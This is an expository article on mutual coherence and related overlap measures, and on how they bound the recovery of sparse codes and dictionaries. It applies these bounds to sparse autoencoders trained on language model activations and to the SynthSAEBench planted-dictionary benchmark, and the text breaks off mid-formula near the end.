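# Mutual coherence and the recovery of sparse dictionaries

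## The recovery problem and how overlap between directions is measured

A sparse dictionary model describes each data point as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a large collection. Engineers have used such models since about 1990 to break down sounds, images and other signals. Researchers now also apply them to a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, hoping that each direction stands for one recognizable property of the text. In both settings the directions usually outnumber the dimensions of the space, so they cannot all be perpendicular. How much they overlap largely determines whether anyone can recover the directions and weights from the data.

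The model is

x = Dz + e.

Here x is a data point with d coordinates, and D is the dictionary, a matrix with d rows and N columns. Each column, called an atom, is a direction scaled to length one. The dictionary is overcomplete when N exceeds d. The code z contains one weight per atom, and nearly all N weights are zero. The atoms with nonzero weight form the support of the code, and their number is the sparsity k (often written L0 in work on neural networks). The noise e is the part of x that the atoms do not account for.

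This equation raises three questions. The first is how to find the code of a given x when D is already known. With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes reproduce x exactly, so the task is to find the sparse one. In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candes and Tao (2004) prove that under one condition only one k-sparse code fits, but this result gives no method for finding it beyond trying every subset of atoms. They also prove that under a stricter condition, L1 minimization finds this code. L1 minimization selects, from all the codes that reproduce x, the one whose absolute weights have the smallest sum, which is a convex problem that computers can solve efficiently.

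Usually, though, D is unknown, and it may not be identifiable, meaning that the data may not determine it. If two atoms always appear together in the same proportion, the data contain only their weighted sum, and a dictionary that merges them into one atom fits just as well. More data of the same kind would not help. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that one can sometimes recover weights accurately with a known dictionary even when samples alone would never reveal that dictionary.

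Even when only one dictionary fits, an algorithm still has to find it from finitely many samples in reasonable time. A uniqueness proof does not provide such an algorithm, and an algorithm that reconstructs the data well may have found the wrong dictionary.

Even perfect data cannot determine the order or signs of the atoms in D, so "recovering the dictionary" always means recovering it up to order and sign. For any invertible N × N matrix Q, Dz = (DQ)(Q⁻¹z), so the dictionary DQ with codes Q⁻¹z produces exactly the same data as D with codes z. Sparsity rules out most choices of Q, because Q⁻¹z will generally have many nonzero entries. But if Q only reorders the atoms or reverses the signs of some, the new code has the same number of nonzero weights, with the same magnitudes. For example, a weight of 3 on an atom becomes a weight of −3 on its negative. Requiring nonnegative weights would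 determine the signs, but the order would remain arbitrary. Fixing every atom at length one removes the remaining freedom, which is scale.

### Measures of overlap

The usual summary of overlap is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms:

μ = max |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| over all i ≠ j,

where a₁, …, a_N are the atoms. It is 0 for perpendicular atoms and 1 if some atom appears twice. Mallat and Zhang had used it as a rule of thumb in the 1990s, and the first theory came from Donoho and Huo (2001), in *Uncertainty principles and ideal atomic decomposition*. They mixed spikes with sinusoids, two families that overlap very little, and proved that a signal made of fewer than half the square root of its length in atoms has only one representation that sparse, which L1 minimization finds. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal)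 dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, moved from pairs of bases to general dictionaries.

Coherence is a "blunt instrument", in the words of Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, because it depends on the single worst pair. Tropp's own replacement is the cumulative coherence μ₁(k), the largest total overlap between one atom and any k others:

μ₁(k) = max Σ |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩|, summing over i in a set of k atoms that excludes j.

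The cumulative coherence μ₁(k) equals μ at k = 1 and never exceeds kμ, but it may stay far below that. Tropp gives the example of a dictionary of decaying pulses in which atoms i and j have inner product β^|i−j| for some β below 1. The coherence is β, so kμ grows without limit as k increases, while μ₁(k) stays under 2β/(1 − β) for every k. With β = 1/4, this bound is 2/3, while kμ is 2.5 at k = 10.

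Coherence and μ₁(k) are both computed from the Gram matrix G = DᵀD, the N × N matrix of inner products between atoms, which has ones on its diagonal. Coherence is the largest absolute value of any off-diagonal entry, and μ₁(k) is the largest sum of the absolute values of k off-diagonal entries in one row. Because both use absolute values, neither reflects cancellation between overlaps of opposite sign.

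The spectral norm ‖D‖ is the greatest factor by which D can stretch any code, and its square is the largest eigenvalue of G. It becomes large when many atoms lean towards a common direction, even if each pair overlaps only slightly. But it averages over the whole dictionary, so it can take its best possible value even when the dictionary is full of duplicates.

Restricted isometry narrows the same idea to sparse codes. Candes and Tao define the constant δₖ as the smallest number for which

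(1 − δₖ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖z‖²

holds for every code z with at most k nonzero weights. In terms of the Gram matrix, every eigenvalue of every k × k block that k atoms cut out of G must lie within δₖ of 1. The restriction to small groups has a simple reason. If a handful of atoms has a weighted sum of zero, then moving half of them across the equals sign gives two different sparse codes for one data point. A linear dependence that needs hundreds of atoms does no such damage. The same reasoning gives uniqueness: two k-sparse codes for the same point differ by a vector with at most 2k nonzero weights that D sends to zero, and δ₂ₖ < 1 forbids that unless the codes are equal.

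Four artificial dictionaries show how far the measures can come apart. The entries follow directly from the definitions.

| Dictionary | μ | μ₁(9) | ‖D‖² | δ₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at cosine 0.9, all other atoms perpendicular | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Ten atoms at cosine 0.9 with each other, all others perpendicular | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| A large orthonormal basis with every atom listed twice | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
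| 1,000 atoms, every pair at cosine 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 100.9 | 0.9 |

Coherence is the same for one closely overlapping pair of atoms as for a tight cluster of ten, but cumulative coherence is nine times larger for the cluster. The doubled basis has the smallest spectral norm possible for a dictionary with N = 2d, even though half its atoms are redundant. In the last row, coherence is low, and only the spectral norm shows that the atoms lean in a common direction.

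The cluster of ten also shows a weakness of δₖ. Its value of 8.1 comes entirely from the upper inequality, because the ten atoms add up when their weights share a sign. The smallest eigenvalue of the block is positive (0.1), so the atoms are linearly independent and noiseless codes remain unique. However, modest noise can hide the difference between two cluster atoms, because swapping one for the other moves the data point by only about 0.45, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular atoms.

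A standard result about eigenvalues, Gershgorin's theorem, links the measures. Every eigenvalue of G lies within some row's off-diagonal absolute sum of 1, and applying this to the k × k blocks gives

δₖ ≤ μ₁(k − 1) ≤ (k − 1)μ

whenever the atoms have length one, as Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, proves in detail. The inequalities do not reverse. The six long diagonals of a regular icosahedron, taken as atoms in three dimensions, all meet at an absolute cosine of 1/√5, about 0.447, so μ₁(5) is about 2.24. Because the signs partly cancel, δ₆ is only 1.

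People still use coherence mostly because they can compute it. For 16,384 atoms, it takes about 134 million inner products, which a modern machine can handle easily. Computing δₖ directly from its definition at k = 34 would mean inspecting roughly 10¹⁰⁵ subsets. Coherence gives guarantees that one can check on an actual dictionary, but they severely limit k.

### The smallest possible coherence

An overcomplete dictionary cannot have zero coherence, and the Welch bound gives the floor:

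μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

The proof starts from the eigenvalues of G, which sum to N because its diagonal entries do. At most d of them are nonzero because the atoms are d-dimensional vectors, so the sum of their squares is at least N²/d. This sum equals the sum of all squared entries of G, and the diagonal contributes N. The squares of the N(N − 1) off-diagonal entries therefore total at least N(N − d)/d, and the largest square is at least the average.

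When N is much larger than d, the lower bound on coherence is close to 1/√d, so adding atoms barely raises it. A dictionary reaches the bound only if every pair of atoms has the same absolute cosine and the atoms' energy is spread evenly over all directions, which makes it an equiangular tight frame. Such frames exist only for certain pairs of N and d. In *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, Strohmer and Heath study the general case, where the lowest achievable coherence may be above the bound.

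Three unit vectors at 120 degrees in the plane are small enough to work through by hand. Take

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The inner products of a₁ with a₂ and with a₃ are both −1/2, and that of a₂ with a₃ is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, so μ = 1/2. Each atom has two neighbours, so μ₁(1) = 1/2 and μ₁(2) = 1. The Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 0, 3/2 and 3/2, so the dictionary's spectral norm is √(3/2), about 1.22. The Gram matrix of any two atoms has eigenvalues 1/2 and 3/2, so δ₂ = 1/2, while all three atoms together give δ₃ = 1. With d = 2 and N = 3, the Welch bound is √(1/4) = 1/2. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses these vectors as an example of a dictionary whose coherence equals this bound.

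No three directions in a plane have lower coherence, yet recovery still fails beyond k = 1. Since δ₂ is below 1, no two codes with a single active atom give the same point. But a₁ + a₂ = −a₃, so a code with two active atoms gives the same point as a code with one. Shi and colleagues note that activating all three atoms equally gives the same point as activating none, because the atoms sum to zero. No decoder can therefore distinguish those two codes.

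### Sparse autoencoders and planted dictionaries

For language models, the standard way to estimate a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write it as two steps, which in the present letters are

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The columns of the decoder W_dec are the learned atoms, z is the estimated code, b and b_enc are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero. Training adjusts the parameters together to make the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping z sparse. Some designs penalize the sum of the weights in z; others, such as TopK, keep only the k largest. L1 minimization would run a separate search for every data point, whereas the encoder uses one matrix multiplication and a cutoff. This makes the encoder fast enough for hundreds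 of millions of samples, but its codes are only approximate.

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, if there is one, so researchers test recovery with a planted dictionary. They choose D, multiply it by sparse codes they generate, train the autoencoder on the resulting points, and check whether it recovers the atoms. In SynthSAEBench the planted dictionary has N = 16,384 atoms in d = 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score a trained SAE by computing the absolute cosine between every learned and every planted atom, finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and averaging over the matched pairs. Taking absolute values and matching the atoms keeps differences in sign and order from affecting the score. Researchers can also use a planted dictionary to check the evaluation methods themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*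 (2026) describes a "perfect oracle" built from 4,096 of the planted atoms and their exact weights, alongside deliberately ruined SAEs with random weights or a shuffled decoder.

Across two experiments, explained variance did not reliably indicate how well an SAE had recovered the atoms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a TopK autoencoder with 100 active atoms per point explained 95% of the variance in SynthSAEBench data and reached a mean best-match cosine of 0.83 with the planted atoms. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which also trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the data on their own, explained 84% of the variance but reached a cosine of only 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found nearly the opposite ranking, with Matryoshka SAEs recovering atoms best despite poor reconstruction. The two experiments used different sparsity settings and different scores, so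 the ranking of designs looks unsettled.

The geometry of the planted atoms matters as much as their number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw their atoms at random and then run 100 steps of gradient descent to push them further apart. The absolute cosine between an atom and its closest neighbour then averages about 0.15, while the Welch bound for a dictionary of that shape is 0.035. The benchmark includes hierarchies, in which a child atom can be active only when its parent is, but these affect only the codes, and parent and child atoms point in unrelated directions.

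## The worst-case bound for a known dictionary

Anyone who plants a dictionary D knows it exactly and can study the recovery of the codes alone. If a data point's code has k active atoms and k is below (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the coherence of D, then that code is the unique sparsest one for the data point. Two standard fast algorithms also find it exactly, whichever atoms are active and whatever their weights. Because this guarantee allows no exceptions, it covers only codes with very few active atoms.

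### Why a sufficiently sparse code is unique

Suppose that p atoms are linearly dependent, so that c₁a₁ + … + c_p a_p = 0 with at least one coefficient different from zero. Let cⱼ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product of both sides with aⱼ gives

cⱼ = −Σ cᵢ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summing over i ≠ j.

The right side has p − 1 terms, each at most μ|cⱼ| in absolute value. Hence |cⱼ| ≤ (p − 1)μ|cⱼ|, so p ≥ 1 + 1/μ, and any set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ atoms is linearly independent. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give the same argument using the Gram matrix. When (p − 1)μ < 1, the Gram matrix of any p atoms is diagonally dominant, meaning the 1 on the diagonal exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. By Gershgorin's theorem, all its eigenvalues are then positive,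 so the atoms are independent.

Donoho and Elad coined the word spark for the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. The argument above shows that

spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

Let z be a code with k nonzero weights, and let w be a different code for the same data point, with k′ nonzero weights. Then D(z − w) = 0, so the atoms at the nonzero entries of z − w are linearly dependent. There are at least spark(D) of these atoms and at most k + k′, so k + k′ ≥ spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ. If k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, then k′ > k, so z is the unique sparsest code. Anyone who finds such a code, by any method, can therefore prove it optimal by counting its nonzero weights.

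Using the spark directly gives a sharper result, that every k-sparse code is unique exactly when k < spark(D)/2. Tropp credits this theorem to 2003 papers by Donoho and Elad and by Gribonval and Nielsen. But computing the spark, like computing δₖ, requires searching through subsets of atoms, so in practice people use coherence instead.

For four values of μ, the bound gives the following limits, each with a dictionary that fails at the next k.

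| μ | (1 + 1/μ)/2 | Largest guaranteed k | Failure with one more active atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 5 | 11 atoms, every inner product −0.1: six of them sum to minus the other five |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 6 atoms, every inner product −0.2: three of them sum to minus the other three |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 atoms at 120 degrees: two of them sum to minus the third |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1 | 2 atoms at cosine 0.9 and a third along their difference: a₁ − a₂ ≈ 0.45a₃ |

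The first three examples are regular simplices, sets of d + 1 equally spaced directions in d dimensions, whose atoms sum to zero. Tropp uses this family to show that the bound is the best possible. A much larger dictionary can contain a simplex and have the same coherence, so large dictionaries can fail in the same way. For these values of μ, no formula that uses μ alone could guarantee a larger k.

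### Two algorithms and one condition

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) finds a code by building its support one atom at a time. It starts with the data point x as the residual, the part still unexplained, and picks the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest in absolute value. It then uses least squares to refit the weights of all the atoms chosen so far, subtracts the fit from x to get a new residual, and repeats until the residual is zero. Plain matching pursuit, the older variant, skips the refit and subtracts only the newest atom's contribution, so it may have to return to the same atom later. OMP never picks an atom twice, because each refit leaves the residual perpendicular to every atom already chosen.

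Each step of OMP compares the residual with all N atoms, so k steps take roughly k times as much compute as one pass through an SAE's encoder. Despite the extra compute, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) trains SAEs whose atoms each use only a few coordinates, then runs OMP on the trained decoder in place of the encoder. OMP improved reconstruction more than the other decoding algorithms in the comparison.

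Basis pursuit is Chen, Donoho and Saunders's name for L1 minimization over a dictionary. It solves a linear program to find all the weights at once, minimizing the sum of their absolute values, instead of selecting atoms one by one.

The two procedures look unrelated, yet Tropp found a single condition under which both succeed. Let S be the support of the true code and D_S the matrix of its k active atoms, which must be linearly independent. The matrix D_S⁺ = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀ turns any vector into the weights of its best least-squares fit by the active atoms. Tropp's exact recovery condition is

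‖D_S⁺aⱼ‖₁ < 1 for every inactive atom aⱼ,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. In words, when the active atoms approximate an inactive one as closely as they can, the absolute weights they need add up to less than 1.

For OMP, suppose that every choice so far has been correct. The residual r is then a combination of active atoms, and for such a vector

⟨aⱼ, r⟩ = ⟨D_S⁺aⱼ, D_Sᵀr⟩.

The entries of D_Sᵀr are the inner products of r with the active atoms. For an inactive atom aⱼ, |⟨aⱼ, r⟩| is therefore at most ‖D_S⁺aⱼ‖₁ times the largest absolute value among these entries, and under the condition it is strictly smaller than that largest value. OMP therefore selects an active atom, and the new residual is again a combination of active atoms. After k steps, OMP has found them all.

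For basis pursuit, take any other code w with Dw = x. It must use at least one inactive atom, because the active ones are independent and represent x in only one way. Applying D_S⁺ to both sides of x = Dw gives the true weights as Σ wⱼD_S⁺aⱼ, so

‖z‖₁ ≤ Σ |wⱼ| ‖D_S⁺aⱼ‖₁ < Σ |wⱼ| = ‖w‖₁.

The strict inequality holds because ‖D_S⁺aⱼ‖₁ equals 1 for an active atom and is less than 1 for an inactive one. Every rival code therefore has a larger absolute sum than the true one.

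The condition depends on which atoms are active but not on their weights. It is close to necessary for OMP. Tropp shows that if all k-sparse codes are unique but the condition fails for some support, then some weights on that support make OMP pick a wrong atom at the first step. OMP may still succeed with other weights on the same atoms, but Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011) prove in *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* that some dictionaries contain subsets of atoms that OMP never recovers.

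### From the condition back to coherence

Nobody knows the support in advance, so a useful test has to cover every support of size k. Write D_S⁺aⱼ as (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹ applied to D_Sᵀaⱼ. The second factor lists the overlaps of aⱼ with k other atoms, so its absolute sum is at most the cumulative coherence μ₁(k). The first factor is the inverse of a Gram block, the identity plus a matrix whose columns have absolute sums of at most μ₁(k − 1). Expanding the inverse as a geometric series shows that it multiplies absolute sums by at most 1/(1 − μ₁(k − 1)). Together,

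‖D_S⁺aⱼ‖₁ ≤ μ₁(k) / (1 − μ₁(k − 1)),

and the right side is below 1 whenever

μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1.

This is Tropp's cumulative-coherence guarantee. Replacing μ₁(k) with its upper bound kμ gives (2k − 1)μ < 1, which is the same condition as k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. The algorithms therefore succeed whenever the coherence bound guarantees uniqueness.

The cumulative bound can allow far more active atoms than the simple one. In Tropp's dictionary of decaying pulses with β = 1/5, coherence is 0.2, so the simple bound guarantees recovery for at most two active atoms. But μ₁(k) stays below 1/2 for every k, so both algorithms recover any finite combination of pulses. The cumulative bound helps little, however, if even one pair of atoms is close together. For k = 2 it requires μ₁(1) + μ₁(2) < 1, which implies μ < 1/2. Two atoms within 60 degrees of each other therefore limit the guarantee to k = 1, even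 for codes that use neither of them.

Structure in the dictionary can also raise the bound. For a dictionary made of two orthonormal bases, codes are unique when k < 1/μ, and Elad and Bruckstein proved that basis pursuit finds them when k < (√2 − 1/2)/μ, about 0.91/μ. In *On Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases* (2003), Feuer and Nemirovski showed that the basis pursuit limit is exact, using spikes and the columns of a Hadamard matrix (an orthonormal basis whose entries all have the same size).

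Their construction first produces a failure in 128 dimensions, where μ is about 0.088. Eight Hadamard atoms with weight √2 add up to sixteen spikes with weight 1. Subtracting three of those spikes gives a point with two codes. One has 11 nonzero weights whose absolute values add up to 14.3, and the other has the 13 remaining spikes, with a sum of 13. The 11-atom code is the unique sparsest one because 11 is below 1/μ ≈ 11.3, but basis pursuit does not return it because its sum is larger. Here the two-basis theorem guarantees recovery up to k = 10, and the general bound only up to k = 6.

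### Penalized regression and noise

With noisy data, demanding Dz = x exactly makes little sense. A common alternative, which statisticians call the Lasso, minimizes

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

for some penalty λ > 0. Whether it selects the right atoms depends on the signs of the weights as well as on the support.

To see why, leave the noise out for a moment and suppose that the solution has the correct support S and the correct signs, collected in a vector s of +1s and −1s. At the minimum, each active atom has inner product λ with the residual, times the sign of its weight, while no inactive atom may exceed λ in absolute value. The first requirement determines the residual completely, as λ(D_S⁺)ᵀs. The second then becomes

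|⟨D_S⁺aⱼ, s⟩| ≤ 1 for every inactive atom aⱼ.

The penalty λ cancels out of this inequality, so no choice of λ lets the Lasso recover a support that violates it. The irrepresentable condition of Zhao and Yu (2006) is the strict version, in which the left side stays below 1 by a fixed margin. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, they prove that, apart from a technicality, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the Lasso to select the right variables as data accumulate.

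The exact recovery condition is the irrepresentable condition imposed for all sign patterns at once, because the largest value of ⟨D_S⁺aⱼ, s⟩ over all choices of signs is ‖D_S⁺aⱼ‖₁. Low coherence therefore implies the irrepresentable condition, whose left side is at most kμ/(1 − (k − 1)μ). With μ = 0.1, this bound is 0.375 at k = 3 and 0.83 at k = 5. The irrepresentable condition can hold when the exact recovery condition fails. For example, if the best fit to an inactive atom has weights 0.6 and −0.6 on two active atoms, the absolute values sum to 1.2, which violates the exact recovery condition. If both active atoms have positive coefficients in the signal, however, the two contributions cancel and the irrepresentable condition holds.

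Noise also distorts the weights, even when the support is right. If someone reveals S and fits the weights by least squares, Gershgorin's theorem puts the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram block at 1 − (k − 1)μ or higher, so

‖ẑ − z‖² ≤ ‖e‖² / (1 − (k − 1)μ).

As (k − 1)μ approaches 1, the right side grows without limit. Active atoms taken from a simplex attain the bound exactly. Their sum is nearly zero, so a small disturbance in x looks like a large change in the code.

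The error bound is larger when the support must also be found. In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) bounded the error of the sparsest code that fits x to within the noise level, and of the code with the smallest sum of absolute values that does so. The squared error is at most 4‖e‖²/(1 − (2k − 1)μ) for the first and 4‖e‖²/(1 − (4k − 1)μ) for the second. For μ = 0.1, the largest possible ratio of squared code error to squared noise is as follows.

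| k | Support known | Sparsest code that fits | Smallest absolute sum that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 40 | no guarantee |
| 10 | 10 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

OMP attains the error in the "support known" column if the smallest active weight stands far enough above the noise. The condition, as Bruckstein and colleagues give it, is

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 − ‖e‖/(μ z_min),

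where z_min is the smallest nonzero weight in absolute value. At μ = 0.1 and k = 3, every active weight must exceed four times the length of the noise vector; at k = 5, twenty times. These figures allow for noise pointing in the most damaging direction, so they are pessimistic about ordinary random noise.

The guarantee is weaker for data that are only roughly sparse. Tropp proves that if μ₁(k) ≤ 1/3, the reconstruction error after k steps of OMP is at most √(1 + 6k) times the error from the best choice of k atoms, or about 5.6 times when k = 5.

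### The ceiling of order √d

The Welch bound limits the number of active atoms, k, for which coherence can guarantee recovery. If N is at least 2d, coherence exceeds 1/√(2d), so the largest guaranteed k is below (1 + √(2d))/2. When N is many times larger than d, the limit falls to about (1 + √d)/2. Doubling the guaranteed k therefore takes about four times as many dimensions. Adding atoms need not increase coherence. For some d, one can combine d + 1 orthonormal bases of complex vectors into a dictionary of d(d + 1) atoms and keep μ at 1/√d.

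SynthSAEBench has 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active. Even if a dictionary of this size reached the Welch bound, the guarantee would hold only up to k = 14. For the atoms actually planted, μ is at least the mean nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.15, so the guarantee stops at k = 3 or earlier. Covering k = 34 with the same number of atoms would take at least 3,524 dimensions.

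Cumulative coherence does not escape the ceiling. The proof of the Welch bound implies that some atom has squared overlaps with the others totalling at least (N − d)/d. If μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1 for some k of 2 or more, that atom's k largest overlaps contribute less than 1/2 to the total, and each remaining overlap is below 1/(2k − 1). The total can reach (N − d)/d only if

2k − 1 < √(Nd / (N − 1.5d)),

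provided N exceeds 1.5d. For the SynthSAEBench shape this again gives k ≤ 14. The decaying pulses avoid the limit because they are linearly independent, so any finite set of them spans as many dimensions as it has members.

Researchers still use the bound in theorems about language models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study concepts such as days of the week, whose activations trace a curve or surface instead of a single direction. They prove that if μ < 1/(2k − 1), which is the classical bound rearranged, k atoms spanning the subspace around such a shape can represent all of it. Even for a shape that needs only two dimensions, this condition requires every pair of atoms in the dictionary to have an absolute cosine below 1/3. The theorem concerns an idealized sparse decoder, and a trained encoder may do worse.

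Mendoza-Smith also derives a recovery guarantee for OMP from cumulative coherence, but cautions that it does not cover the paper's own experiments. The main experiment uses k = 64 and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions. Coherence cannot guarantee recovery beyond k = 12 for any dictionary of that size.

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) push decoder atoms apart during training by penalizing the squared cosines between them, and a stronger penalty lowers the total. But a low average squared cosine does not guarantee recovery, because one duplicated atom among thousands raises μ to 1 while hardly changing the average.

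Coherence can also be a poor guide when a dictionary has no close pairs. Bruckstein and colleagues drew 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions. The spark of such a dictionary is 101 with probability 1, so every code with up to 50 active atoms is unique. Their dictionary had a coherence of 0.424, which guarantees recovery only for k = 1. In their tests, OMP and basis pursuit both recovered codes with random supports and weights for every k up to 26.

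## Why random near-orthogonal dictionaries are easy to recover from

In SynthSAEBench, an average of 34 atoms are active at once. No dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions has low enough coherence for the worst-case bound to guarantee recovery with that many active. Yet someone who knows the planted dictionary can recover nearly all of the codes. This is possible because the overlaps between planted atoms are random as well as small, so they mostly cancel when many atoms are active, and atoms that are active together resemble each other no more than any other atoms do.

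### How much random directions overlap

For two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions, the squared cosine averages exactly 1/d, because the squared cosines of one vector with d perpendicular axes add up to 1. In 768 dimensions, the cosine is close to normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. The Welch bound for a dictionary of this shape is 0.035. These values are close because the proof of the Welch bound sets a minimum for the root-mean-square overlap, and random atoms almost reach that minimum, although their most extreme pairs overlap much more.

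Each atom has 16,383 possible neighbours, and the closest typically has a cosine of about 0.15, a little over four standard deviations from zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution of the largest overlap. If F is the cumulative distribution of the squared cosine, all N − 1 overlaps stay below t with probability F(t²)^(N−1). They also give the approximation √(ln N/d), but it comes to only 0.11 here. The leading term should be √(2 ln N/d), which is about 0.16.

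The largest cosine over all 134 million pairs is about 0.21, nearly six standard deviations from the mean. Candès and Plan (2008), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, give √(2 ln N/d) for the coherence of a random matrix, but that is the largest overlap between one atom and the others. The leading term for the largest overlap over all pairs is √(4 ln N/d), or 0.22.

A coherence of 0.21 guarantees recovery only up to k = 2, compared with k = 14 at the Welch bound. The benchmark's 100 orthogonalization steps probably change little, because they reduce the sum of squared cosines, which for random atoms is already within about 5% of its minimum. The reported nearest-neighbour average of 0.15 is also what random directions give without these steps.

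### Why the overlaps mostly cancel

Suppose that 34 atoms are active, each with weight 1. The simplest way to test whether atom aⱼ is active is to compute its score ⟨aⱼ, x⟩. If aⱼ is inactive, the score is pure interference, a sum of 34 cosines. The worst-case analysis has to allow for all of them being as large as possible and sharing a sign, which gives 34 × 0.21, or about 7. But random cosines are as often negative as positive, so their variances add instead of their sizes, and the standard deviation of the sum is

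√(k/d) = √(34/768) ≈ 0.21.

(This equals the coherence only by coincidence.) The interference on one atom is therefore small compared with a true score near 1. However, with 16,350 inactive atoms, the largest of their scores is about four standard deviations out, at 0.83. True scores fluctuate by a similar amount, and the smallest of the 34 is typically about 0.57.

Under these normal approximations, a one-step rule that keeps the 34 highest scores therefore selects about 30 of the 34 active atoms and about four inactive ones. An SAE encoder can do somewhat better because it can compute each score with a learned direction instead of the atom itself. Tilting that direction away from the atoms that are active most often removes part of the interference.

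An iterative solver such as OMP gains more, because only its best candidate has to be right at each step, and removing each correct atom also removes that atom's interference. The estimates below assume equal weights and ignore the small bias from removing the highest-scoring atoms first.

| Active atoms still in the residual | Standard deviation of interference | Largest false score | Largest true score |
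|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The first step is the hardest, and even there the margin is comfortable.

Schnass and Vandergheynst, in *Average Performance Analysis for Thresholding*, turned this cancellation into a theorem for the one-step rule. They allow any support and any absolute weights, but they draw the signs of the weights at random. The relevant measure of overlap is then the root of the summed squares,

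μ₂(k) = max √(Σ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩²), summing over i in a set of k atoms that excludes j,

which is at most √k μ, while cumulative coherence can reach kμ. Their proof sets a cutoff at half the smallest active weight and bounds the chance that interference on any atom crosses it. For N atoms, the rule fails with probability below

2N exp(−c r² / μ₂(k)²),

where r is the ratio of the smallest active weight to the largest and c is 1/128 for random plus and minus signs. The factor r² is the price of doing everything in one step, since a weak atom has to compete with the interference from strong ones.

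In their simulations with a dictionary of spikes and cosines in 256 to 4,096 dimensions, the one-step rule recovered complete supports up to roughly k = 0.3d/ln N. The constant 0.3 is fitted to those simulations and is far better than the theorem's. Extrapolating the formula to SynthSAEBench's d and N gives a limit in the low twenties, which is consistent with the one-step rule making a few mistakes at k = 34.

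The random-sign theorems apply to the benchmark even though the weights in its codes are never negative, because the atoms supply the random signs. Replacing a random atom by its negative leaves the distribution of the dictionary unchanged, and the orthogonalization steps preserve this symmetry because they depend only on squared cosines.

### Guarantees for most codes

The same idea works for the more powerful solvers. The squared entries in each row of the Gram matrix add up to at most ‖D‖². A random support of k atoms includes a fraction k/N of the row's entries, so an atom's squared overlaps with the support add up to about k‖D‖²/N or less. For a tight frame, whose atoms spread their energy evenly over all directions, this bound is k/d. One very large overlap could still push the sum well above its average, so the theorems limit μ as well as the spectral norm.

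Tropp, in *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries*, proves such a result for the Gram block of a random support S. If D is a tight frame with at least 2d atoms, then the expected size of D_SᵀD_S − I, measured by its largest absolute eigenvalue, is at most

C √(μ² k log(k + 1)),

provided that this expression is below 1. The worst-case bound on the same quantity is (k − 1)μ. When μ is about 1/√d, the new bound allows k to grow almost in proportion to d, as d/log d, instead of stopping near √d.

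An atom outside the support can also cause trouble if it resembles the active atoms as a group. *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2013) notes that this is rare because such an atom would have to be close to most of the k active atoms, not just one. For a dictionary of the benchmark's shape, the largest root-sum-of-squares overlap between the support and any of the 16,350 outside atoms is typically about 0.31, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary outside atom. Tropp (2008), in *Norms of random submatrices and sparse approximation*, bounds this quantity for general dictionaries.

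Candès and Plan combine the two bounds into a theorem about the Lasso. They choose the support uniformly at random and the signs by coin flips, and require

μ ≤ A/log N and k ≤ cN/(‖D‖² log N)

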